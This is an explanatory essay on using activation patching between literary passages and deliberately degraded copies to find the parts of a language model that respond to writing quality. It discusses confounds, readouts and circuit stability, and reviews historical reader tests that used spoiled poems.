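# Using deliberately degraded literary passages to locate the parts of a language model that respond to writing quality

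## Activation patching and the proposal to use degraded prose

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular output. An experimenter runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have used it mostly on questions with a single right answer, such as which city a landmark is in. A more unusual use would be to patch between a good literary passage and a deliberately worsened copy, and look for the parts of a language model that respond to writing quality.

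### The parts of a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a logit, an unbounded raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Mary" is 3 higher than that of "John", the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability.

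The residual stream is the vector at one token position as it passes up through the layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and both work by addition: they compute something from the current vectors and add the result to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum,

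$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the starting vectors of the tokens. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the last word of a sentence can bring in a name from near the beginning. An MLP applies the same transformation at every position separately, and researchers have traced a good deal of factual recall to these blocks. The single units inside an MLP are neurons. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can take out one term, put another in its place and leave the other terms at that layer as they were.

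### One patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, usually completes this sentence with the right name, "Mary".

1. In the clean run, the model processes this sentence, and the experimenter saves the output of every attention head.
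2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary". The right completion is now "John". One token differs, while the length, the grammar and the setting stay the same.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen head the experimenter overwrites the output with the saved clean one. Everything after that head then runs on the mixture.
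4. The readout is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experimenter compares it across the three runs, then repeats the patch for the next head.

A raw change in logits is hard to compare between sentences, so the usual practice is to divide it by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{recovery score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

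In an invented example, the readout is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises it to −1.5. The score is (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, so patching this head alone restores a quarter of the difference. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean readout. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses the same fraction and treats a negative value as a sign that the component suppresses the right answer. Scores above 1 also occur. Barez and colleagues warn that the fraction becomes hard to interpret when the clean and corrupted readouts are close, because the denominator is then near zero.

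Even on this well-studied task, patching heads one at a time misses important ones. Zhang and Nanda averaged each head's effect over 500 sentences and flagged every head whose effect was two standard deviations from the mean. All the flagged heads belonged to the circuit (the set of components that work together on the task) that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. But when the corruption consisted of swapping names, the method flagged only one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the recipient's name into the answer and are among the components most central to the task.

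Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt, whereas the older technique, ablation, sets it to zero or to an average. The second prompt lets the experimenter choose which property of the text to study. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's internal states carry many properties of that text, including that it is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component disturbs the answer if the component matters for any of these. Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" brings out the components that deal with the landmark, and states from an Italian version bring out the ones that deal with the language.

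Activation patching can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will reveal the components that register which leader it is. It won't reveal the components that make the answer a country, since the answer to both prompts is a country.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above copies clean states into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a single clean state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted states into the clean run, which tests whether the clean state is necessary for the answer. The two tests can give completely different results, even though they look symmetrical.

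Suppose a component produces the right answer only if two earlier heads both supply the right input. Denoising one head doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the answer. If the right input from either head is enough, noising one has no effect, because the other still supplies what is needed, but denoising either one restores the answer. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss real components, and which ones are missed depends on how the components are connected, which nobody knows in advance.

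Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the starting vectors of the two words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Patching in the neuron's clean state is enough to restore the answer because that state already includes the effect of the clean head before it. A high recovery score late in the model is therefore weak evidence about where the computation happened, since the patch may just be carrying over a finished result.

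Backup heads are an example of the second case in real models. When an experimenter ablates a name mover head, another head starts doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which would leave only 30% of the component's normal effect for noising to detect. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, as one would expect with this kind of redundancy.

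### Replacing the fact with a good passage

The proposal replaces the pair of names with a pair of passages. The clean text might be a paragraph of *Mrs Dalloway*, and the corrupted text the same paragraph with its imagery scrambled, its figures of speech turned into clichés or its rhythm broken. The experimenter runs a model on both and records a proxy for quality, such as a rating or the gap between the logits of "good" and "bad" after a question about the passage. Patching then proceeds as before, and any component that moves the degraded passage's score towards the original's is a candidate. As with the landmarks, the appeal is that the pair keeps other things roughly fixed, here the characters, setting and events, which would all vary in a comparison between Woolf and an unrelated bad novel.

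A candidate component counts as quality-sensitive only if patching it shifts the readout for reasons other than length, content, familiarity or probability. A famous paragraph differs from its degraded copy in several of these ways. For example, the model may have been trained on Woolf's version many times but never on the degraded copy.

The most basic difficulty is that a good sentence has many acceptable continuations, so prose has no correct next word in the way that "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes one form of patching as ill-defined when there is no correct answer, and proposes a substitute for open-ended output. The model first writes a response. The experimenter then patches in states from a run where padding tokens replace the response, and looks for the components the model needs to reproduce what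 it wrote. This method is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't help much here because it finds the components behind whatever the model wrote, good or bad.

So the quality number has to come from somewhere else, and it is much less precise than a logit difference between two names. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, a paper from the company Pageshift Entertainment, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can verify writing directly, as they can mathematics or code. They also claim that language models cannot reliably tell good writing from bad. If so, a patch would have no preference for the original to restore. Even if that claim is too strong, a weak preference is enough to make recovery scores unreliable. If a model rates the original 7.1 and the degraded copy 6.9, a patch that raises the copy to 7.2 gets a recovery score of 1.5, even though the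 change could easily be noise.

Quality, including the rhythm of a paragraph, also depends on many words at once, whereas Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token. Machine translation poses a milder version of this problem. *Translation Heads* (2026) gets around it by appending the same already-translated words to the clean and the corrupted prompt and then patching the prediction of the next word. This works when one word accounts for most of what the experimenter wants to measure. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) ranks attention heads using whole generated responses, which is more encouraging for prose. Heads chosen this way steered a model better than heads chosen at random or with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on internal states). So long outputs don't rule out localisation,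 although a concept that one can steer towards is probably much better defined than good prose.

Patching at a given position also assumes that position 40 in one text corresponds to position 40 in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle damaged prompts, limited patching to corruptions that preserve length and excluded any example where the token counts differed. Swapping one adjective for another of the same token length keeps the passages aligned, but splitting a long sentence into four short ones shifts every later token. Changes to rhythm and structure, arguably the most literary ones, are therefore the hardest to patch word by word. An experimenter could patch only at a shared final position, such as the end of an identical question placed after both passages, but that is late in the computation, where the "Nobel Peace" problem is worst.

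Finally, readers disagree about quality. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, dropped the originality score for one of its idea-generation tasks from the final results because human raters agreed too little about it. That task involved listing ideas, so it bears on literary prose only by analogy. Zierstek and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that readers often agree on whether a story is well written and struggle mainly to explain why. Using a degraded copy eases the problem somewhat, because readers don't have to share a scale of literary merit. They only have to agree on which of two versions of a paragraph is better, and that agreement can be tested.

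If a model's rating draws on several overlapping cues, then, as with the backup heads discussed earlier, noising any single component might barely change the rating even if that component matters.

### What researchers have published

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full design, which combines degraded literary passages, activation patching between the original and the degraded copy, and a readout of quality, though several works contain part of it.

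Degraded literary passages already exist. *What is Good?* (2026) uses five canonical texts, among them *Beloved*, *Mrs Dalloway* and *The Great Gatsby*, each degraded by hand in six ways. One version replaces the richer vocabulary with plain synonyms ("spiteful" becomes "mean"), another makes all the sentences short and uniform, and a third removes sensory detail and metaphor. A model then scored all 35 texts. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) uses information theory to analyse 20 pairs of passages, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English. A writer with more than twenty years' professional experience made the worse version in each pair, for instance by giving characters conventional reactions in place of psychologically convincing ones. This kind of degradation seems closer to what a critic means by bad writing than the kind in *What is Good?*, but it is also much further from a one-token swap.

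Other studies have intervened inside models but measured something else. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched between couplets that differ in one line-ending word, such as "bliss" and "joy", and measured whether the next line's rhyme changed to match. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) ablated neurons that distinguish literary from AI-written prose, but it had no pairs of original and degraded passages to patch between.

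*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) probably comes closest to patching between whole passages. BERT is an older Google model that encodes text and does not continue it. The experimenters copied the values of 62 neurons, 0.67% of the total, from an AI-written news article into the representation of a human-written one. The patch raised the probability that a probe trained to spot AI text gave to the human article being machine-made from 0.007 to 0.654, but in the same round of pairings between donor and target articles, it reversed the probe's verdict for only 47 of 750 targets. The two texts were different articles of similar domain and length, not versions of one text, so the patch may have carried over much more than the marks of machine authorship.

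Zierstek and colleagues searched their own book-writing model for sparse features, a large set of directions in its internal states, only a few of which are active at any token. They tested each feature by measuring its effect on the logit gap between two words. The strongest feature shifted the gap by 1.42 in favour of "conflict" over "peace", and they interpret it as a mechanism for raising the stakes of a story. These tests don't measure prose quality, and a badly written thriller would presumably activate that feature as readily as a well-written one.

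## What a contrast between two passages can identify

When an experimenter patches an attention head from a good passage into its degraded copy, the patch carries over everything that the head computed differently in the two runs. Part of that may reflect the quality of the writing. The rest reflects whatever else the rewrite changed, such as the meaning, the grammar or how easy the words are to predict. To a first approximation these effects add up, so the effect of patching component $c$ on the readout is

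$$E_c = E_c^{\text{quality}} + E_c^{\text{meaning}} + E_c^{\text{plausibility}} + E_c^{\text{syntax}} + \dots$$

The experiment measures only the total. Two heads may each have a recovery score of 0.25, one entirely because of quality and the other entirely because the degraded copy describes something impossible. Properties also interact inside a real network, which makes the total harder to interpret. The total equals the quality term only if the other terms are zero, and a term is zero when the two texts share that property or when the property doesn't affect the readout. The experimenter can therefore try to eliminate the other terms by changing the texts, the readout, or both.

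Averaging over 500 pairs cancels differences whose direction varies from pair to pair, such as a slightly gloomier noun in one pair and a slightly more cheerful one in another, but it doesn't cancel a difference that accompanies the degradation every time. If clichés are always easier to predict than the phrases they replace, the difference in predictability will remain in the average however many pairs are added.

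Two passages can't differ only in quality, because quality depends on words, sense and sound, and making a sentence worse means changing at least one of them. A more realistic requirement is that the experimenter vary each other property that affects the readout while keeping quality about the same, and check that the candidate component doesn't respond.

### One sentence and three degradations

The invented sentence "Rain had worn the step to a shallow bowl" has nine words, as does each of the three degraded copies below.

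| Degraded copy | Positions changed | Meaning | Plausibility | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliché: "Rain had worn the step as smooth as glass" | 6 to 9 | The step is now smooth instead of hollow | Intact | Grammatical, though a comparison replaces "to a shallow bowl" |
| Scrambled image: "Bowl had worn the rain to a shallow step" | 1, 5 and 9 | A bowl now acts on the rain | The event is impossible | Same pattern, but "Bowl" lacks an article |
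| Broken rhythm: "Rain had to a shallow bowl worn the step" | 3 to 9 | Survives, with some effort | Intact | The verb and its object come last, and "had to" looks like an obligation |

The cliché is the most natural of the three, but it still changes a fact about the step. A component that detects hollow shapes would respond to this pair, as would one that detects set phrases. It is debatable whether the second response counts as sensitivity to quality, since "as smooth as glass" is a cliché in large part because it is a set phrase.

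The scrambled image changes only three words, but it's probably the most confounded. A model could give the sentence a low rating just because a bowl can't wear away rain. Patching a component that represents what acts on what might then restore most of the rating. That component isn't especially literary, since models also need it to process news reports and recipes.

Changing the word order to break the rhythm keeps all nine words and roughly the same meaning, but it also breaks the grammar. A component that only detects bad grammar would therefore look sensitive to rhythm.

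Meaning, plausibility and syntax each survive in at least one of the three copies, so a component that restores the readout in all three pairs, tested separately, is harder to explain as just a grammar checker or a sense checker. Pooling the pairs into one dataset would weaken this evidence, because a circuit found on mixed data can score well on tasks that the model handles differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks, addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness, the share of the clean-corrupted difference that a circuit reproduces when everything outside it takes corrupted states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two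 tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found on a 50/50 mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, and 98% of its edges (connections between components) came from one or both of the separate circuits.

Similarly, a "quality circuit" found using passages degraded with a mixture of clichés, scrambled images and broken rhythms could be three unrelated detectors, and we couldn't tell this from its high score.

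Requiring the same component in every pair has a drawback too, because it favours components that matter for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks in a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than ablating those in another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the components that the tasks shared were mostly MLP blocks, and the few heads among them had general-purpose roles.

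Individual neurons were much more specific, but they seldom recurred. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for heads and MLP blocks. An experimenter looking for quality-sensitive neurons could therefore find different ones for every sentence. Heads that seem sensitive to quality could instead be responding to any contrast, which the experimenter could test by patching the same heads in a contrast unrelated to writing and seeing whether they matter as much.

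### When words change places

The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the cliché pair, the states at positions 1 to 5 are identical in the two runs, and patching them has no effect. In the scrambled pair, the first word differs, so the states can differ at all nine positions, including those of "had" and "worn", which the rewrite didn't change. A strong effect at "worn" would mean that information about the strange subject had reached that position, not that anything is wrong with "worn" itself.

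van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a clear case of this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one whose key phrases matched in token length. The readout was the logit of the bracket that opens a citation minus the logit of a full stop. The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" was the same in both prompts, yet patching the state at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. By that point the state apparently carried a mark that the name had already appeared in the document.

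In the earliest layer, copying the starting vector at position 9 from the clean run has exactly the same effect as replacing that word with the one from the clean passage. In the cliché pair, this produces "Rain had worn the step as smooth as bowl", which is worse than either version. The recovery score could well be negative, even though nothing at position 9 suppresses good writing. Restoring the original phrase requires patching positions 6 to 9 together. The phrase's quality depends on its words in combination, as with the component that needs two correct inputs at once.

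Van Dort and Heuss found a similar asymmetry. Corrupting a single middle-layer head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while a clean patch to a single head typically restored only 10 to 30%. If quality works like citation in this respect, noising will reveal more than denoising.

The broken-rhythm pair is harder to patch because words have moved. Position 5 holds "step" in the original and "shallow" in the copy. Patching position 5 into position 5 puts a state computed for "step" where the copy has "shallow", so any effect could come from the rhythm or from the substituted noun. The experimenter could match words instead, copying the clean state of "bowl" from position 9 to position 6, where "bowl" stands in the degraded copy. But the clean "bowl" comes after "worn the step", so its state may include information about both the verb and the step. In the copy those words come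 after position 6, so a state there could not normally contain information about them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-like theory of deep learning, lists this kind of mismatch among the reasons a patch may mislead, since the clean value "may be incompatible with the corrupted context". Matching by position and matching by word are both defensible, but they measure different effects, and neither isolates the effect of rhythm.

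Passages with the same number of words may not have the same number of tokens either. Most tokenisers treat "Bowl" at the start of a sentence and "bowl" in the middle as different tokens, and some may split "Bowl" in two. If that happens, every later token shifts by one, and a patch from position 5 lands on the wrong word even in the scrambled pair, where the words between the swapped nouns haven't moved.

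### Ways to corrupt a text

Rewriting is one of several ways to corrupt an input, and the choice affects which components an experiment finds. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared two other methods on GPT-2 models, which are now very old and small. Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the starting vectors of the key tokens, with a spread three times that of the vectors. Symmetric token replacement replaces the key tokens with similar ones of the same length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16, while replacement produced a barely noticeable one. Across the settings they tested, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement.

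Zhang and Nanda traced part of the discrepancy in the sentences about John and Mary. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After the names were swapped, the heads behaved the same way, with the two names exchanging roles. After noise, they divided their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the clean states of the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise seems to have removed the information and also disrupted the mechanism that uses it, though Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

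Scrambled prose disturbs a model less than noise does because it is made of real words, but training data presumably contains very few sentences in which a bowl wears away rain. A component that restores the rating of such a sentence may only be restoring the model's normal processing of the text. The cliché carries the opposite risk, because it is ordinary English and the literary original is, if anything, the stranger input.

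Even when the replacements are natural, the result depends on which words are replaced. As described earlier, replacing the second "John" missed most of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary", nearly every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda attribute such differences to what each change traces. Exchanging the roles of the two names traces both the value and the position of the answer, while exchanging their places in the sentence traces only the value. By the same logic, adding a cliché and breaking the rhythm are different experiments, and there's no reason to expect them to identify the same components.

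### How stable the results are

If repeating the experiment on slightly different sentences produced a different list of components, the list would be little evidence about quality or anything else. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether the list changes, mostly on tasks with single-word answers. Patching $k$ components on $n$ texts takes on the order of $nk$ runs, so most of these studies use attribution patching, which estimates each patch's effect from gradients.

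Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, to rule out approximation error as a source of variation. The standard deviation of a given edge's effect across inputs was about half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

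They then repeated the whole search on 100 resampled datasets and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the index was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The set of important components also changed as they increased the noise used to corrupt the starting vectors, and the results were least stable at an intermediate noise level. Light and heavy edits of the same kind might therefore point to different components.

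Paraphrased prompts gave a better result in that study, 0.80, but other results on rewording are worse. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one case, they took a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs from one sentence and patched it into the processing of another, and the model came to favour singular verbs. An average over mixed templates can hide such differences, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree.

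Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive wording. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Position alone could make a large difference. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. It therefore seems worth checking whether a dead metaphor in the first sentence of a degraded paragraph involves the same components as one in the last.

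Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) add in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that one head can receive different signals depending on how the prompt is built. So a head found in two passages may not do the same thing in both.

Some of this instability may be harmless, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied only how common the tokens were. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, and the study extracted 75 circuits from five small models, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Each circuit generally worked on the other bands too, although the circuits looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The search method had apparently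 picked different edges from a set of near-equivalent ones.

Degrading a passage often means replacing rare words with common ones. If searches in the original and degraded versions return different components, word frequency alone could produce the difference, and the model may be doing the same thing in both. The better test is to check whether components found on one set of passages have the same effect on another.

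None of these studies used long passages or a readout of quality. Méloux and colleagues note that instability may differ in fuzzier tasks and open-ended writing. It is unlikely to be smaller there, because judging prose involves more words and a weaker signal than choosing between two verb forms.

### Four readouts

An experimenter could measure quality in at least four ways, and each would bring out different components.

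**The log-probability of a fixed continuation.** Here the experimenter places the same next sentence after both passages and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the passage and $y$ the continuation. This suits a model that only predicts text and was never trained to answer questions. The trouble is that the choice of $y$ largely decides what the experiment finds. "Sparrows drank from it" follows naturally from a step worn to a shallow bowl and less naturally from one as smooth as glass, so patching would locate components that represent the hollow. "She locked the door behind her" fits both equally well, but then the passages hardly differ on the readout and there is little to recover.

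A fairer version would use two continuations with the same content, one fresh and one clichéd, and take the difference of their log-probabilities. That would probably locate components that continue a passage's style. But a model can match style, following clichés with more clichés, without treating either style as better.

The experimenter can measure the model's verdict by asking it whether the passage is good or bad and subtracting the logit of "bad" from the logit of "good". Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit differences because they are continuous, respond roughly linearly to each component's contribution, and cancel anything that raises both logits equally. The question is also identical in both runs, so its tokens can be aligned between them. Patching would locate the components through which the passage affects the verdict, along with late ones that only turn a judgement into the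 word "good". The verdict can depend on grammar or plausibility as easily as on style, so for the broken-rhythm sentence the whole effect might come from word order.

This readout is known to produce false positives when a patch simply damages the model. The corrupted run probably favours "bad", so a patch that pushes the two answers towards equality raises the difference. If, for example, the clean difference were +2 and the corrupted one −2, a patch that made the answers equally likely would give a difference of 0 and a recovery score of 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several controls, including patching in states from an unrelated text, which would help expose this problem. If those states also raise the score, the increase can't be attributed to the clean passage. Recording the two logits separately helps too. Van Dort and Heuss measured only the difference, so they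 could not tell whether their late components promoted a citation or suppressed the full stop.

A reward model maps a text to one number, so there are no answer words for a component to make more likely. Patching would locate the components that raise predicted human preference, which may include politeness, length or apparent helpfulness if the model was trained to rate chatbot replies. Unlike a logit difference, a single score has no second term to cancel shared effects, so only the choice of texts can control for them. Any finding would also be about the reward model, which may not process prose in the same way as the model that writes it.

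For both verdicts and reward scores, the gap between the original and the copy may be too small for a reliable recovery score. In an extreme example from Wu and colleagues, a normalised error that should have been close to 0 rose to around 80 for one sentence. The extreme errors across their sentences mostly came from near-zero denominators, and the actual outputs of the circuit and the model were not far apart. Any recovery score for prose should therefore appear with the raw change in the readout.

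**Ratings of sampled continuations.** The experimenter has the model continue each passage, with and without the patch, and readers or another model rate the continuations. This measure comes closest to what a writer would care about, and it would locate the components through which a passage's quality affects what the model writes next. These may be quite different from the components that affect the model's verdict on a passage, since a model could recognise a cliché when asked and still write another.

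Rating sampled continuations requires many samples. If ratings of single continuations have a standard deviation of one point, an average over 400 of them has a standard error of 0.05, which is tolerable when the original and the degraded copy differ by 0.2. The largest model that Li and Subramani studied has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, so a full sweep at that sample size would take about 475,000 rated continuations for one pair of passages. With whole-point ratings, several components may also contribute to a change, but only the one that happens to push the total over a threshold appears to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem for all discrete readouts, and consider such measures better suited to confirming a hypothesis than to exploring. It would be sensible to use the verdict's logit difference for the first sweep, and to sample continuations only for the few components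 it identifies.

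## Reader tests with spoiled poems and edited prose

An experimenter who patches between a good passage and a worse one needs to know that the second passage is worse. Suppose a component adds the same amount to the rating of whichever version is better, and the experimenter has labelled a share $m$ of the pairs the wrong way round. The average change in rating then shrinks to $1 - 2m$ times its true size, which is 80% if 10% of pairs are mislabelled and 28% if 36% are. A recovery score can't reveal the mislabelling, because it divides the effect of the patch by the clean-corrupted gap, and both change sign in a mislabelled pair, so their ratio stays the same.

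Teachers and psychologists started asking readers to compare good poems with spoiled copies about a century ago. They wanted to measure readers' taste and assumed the originals were better, but their results also show how often readers prefer the originals.

### Three ways to spoil a stanza

Abbott and Trabue's *Exercises in Judging Poetry* (Teachers College, Columbia University, 1921) has two series of thirteen sets each. Each set contains an original stanza and three mutilated versions, and the reader writes "Best" above one of the four. By most accounts, one version was sentimental, one prosaic and one metrically clumsy. The sentimental versions falsified the emotional tone of the original by introducing "silly, gushy, affected, or otherwise insincere feelings", according to Green's *Discrimination in Poetry* (1923), an article in the University of Michigan's student newspaper. A panel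 of poets, editors, critics and professors had judged the original the best of the four in every set.

Green and a colleague examined the answers of 90 university seniors who planned to teach English. The seniors made 547 errors in 1,170 choices, so they found the original 53% of the time, or in about 7 sets out of 13. Someone guessing would have found it in 3 or 4. Three seniors made no errors, and 14 got four sets or fewer right. Green thought the test was easy, and it does seem so, since many of the poems were well known, including a stanza by Tennyson and one by Shakespeare. Each series also contained a Mother Goose rhyme that he considered too easy to be worth including.

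A standard correction for guessing makes this result comparable with others. If $p$ is the share of right answers and $g$ the share that guessing would produce, the share of items on which readers really recognised the original is

$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

For the seniors this is (0.53 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 38%. The figure probably understates how well they would do comparing versions in pairs, because a reader who picked the sentimental version may still have preferred the original to the other two.

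### Originals against parodies

Rigg, a psychologist in Oklahoma, simplified the task in the late 1930s. In *Measuring the Ability to Judge Poetry*, he paired each original with one parody, which he wrote himself and tried to make inferior. For example, he changed Byron's "She walks in beauty, like the night" to "My love is very beautiful, as beautiful as night". He started with about a hundred pairs, dropped the ones that made the test less reliable, and divided the remaining 80 into two forms of 40, so guessing gives a score of 20. He asked his experts, 47 literature professors and 3 poets, to ignore what they knew about authorship. A panel of eight also discussed the close cases in detail.

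| Group | People | Median score, Form C | Median score, Form D | Recognised, after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school pupils | 402 | 20.4 | 21.3 | about 4% |
| Undergraduates | 286 | 25.5 | 26.1 | about 29% |
| Experts | 50 | 36.7 | 35.6 | about 81% |

The experts' medians are probably somewhat inflated, because Rigg used their opinions to check the items. Even so, the gap between the groups is very large. If an experimenter asked random undergraduates which of two stanzas was better, about 36% of the answers would contradict the label.

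Asking more readers helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each reader is right 64% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 81% of the time. A majority of three experts who are each right 90% of the time is right about 97% of the time. But a sentimental parody might mislead most untrained readers in the same way, and then a larger panel would only make the wrong label look more certain.

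Rigg's figures don't show whether this happened. The pupils' median score was close to the guessing level, but their scores on the two forms, taken on separate days, correlated at 0.72. Pure guessing would give a correlation near zero. Either most pupils guessed while a skilled minority did well twice, or some pupils consistently preferred the parodies. In the first case, untrained readers add noise to the label. The second case would be worse, because these readers would have a different idea of good poetry.

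In both tests, readers may have chosen correctly because they recognized the passages. Holmes (1957), in *The construction and evaluation of a test of the appreciation of poetry*, complained that some of Rigg's passages "ring a bell", which makes the test partly a memory test for anyone who has read much poetry. Language models have the same advantage with famous poems on a much larger scale. The possibility of recognition makes the seniors' errors more striking, because some of them must have rejected lines they had seen in their school anthologies.

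Holmes also describes one of the few early tests that used prose, Carroll's *Prose Appreciation Test* of 1935. Each item has four paragraphs on one theme, usually from four sources: a classic, a second-rate novel, a pulp publication, and a writer who made the paragraph bad on purpose. Holmes thought the deliberately bad paragraphs were too easy to reject because their faults were mostly illiterate and ungrammatical constructions. High agreement on such items would be weak evidence of literary taste. If an experimenter used them for patching, a grammar checker could account for the whole effect, as with the broken-rhythm sentence.

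### Taught taste

In *A Question of Standards* (1925), the Harvard Crimson objected that Abbott and Trabue's test measured only education, by checking whether people remembered what their lecturers had told them. The article printed Carl Sandburg's "Fog", in which the fog arrives on a cat's feet, beside a spoiled version in which Echo answers that an "all-seeing Eye" sends the fog. On the Crimson's view, a student of the 1920s, trained to admire terse free verse, would pick Sandburg's poem, but a student of 1850 probably wouldn't.

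Scores rise with training, from high-school pupils to undergraduates to experts, but they also vary among people with the same training. Rigg found that a quarter of the pupils beat the average undergraduate, while four of the fifty experts scored below the top quarter of undergraduates on one form. He concluded that the ability depends only partly on training. That seems right, though a pupil may also have learned taste from books at home, which a count of school years would miss.

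A later Canadian thesis, Sanderson's *Measuring students' appreciation of poetry* (1977), points in a similar direction. Sanderson asked 95 pupils to rate the original and an inferior imitation of each of twelve poems. Scores rose between grade 8 and grade 10 but had no significant correlation with silent reading ability, which Sanderson took as a sign that appreciation is a separate ability. But the scores also did not correlate with teachers' assessments of how well the same pupils appreciated poetry, which makes it less clear what the test measured. Holmes cites a 1929 study by Schachtman that found a fairly high correlation between understanding literary passages and judging poetry. The evidence that taste is independent of general reading skill is therefore mixed.

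The Crimson seems largely correct about 1850, and none of these results tests its point, because every reader was from the twentieth century. One of the originals in the test was by Amy Lowell, who for part of the 1910s led the Imagists, a movement that reacted against the abstract and sentimental language of Victorian verse. Choosing her stanza over a sentimental rewrite therefore meant siding with her in a recent dispute. The objection is weaker for the Tennyson stanza, which a student in 1850 would presumably have chosen too.

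The label should therefore state whose judgement it records, such as "worse according to present-day readers with literary training". A component that responds to this contrast could still be interesting, but it may have learned the preferences of a period. Comparing different kinds of degradation would give some idea of how much this matters. If a component responds to sentimental phrases added to a modern poem but not to broken metre in a Victorian one, sentimentality explains the response better than overall quality does.

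### Disagreement without a matched copy

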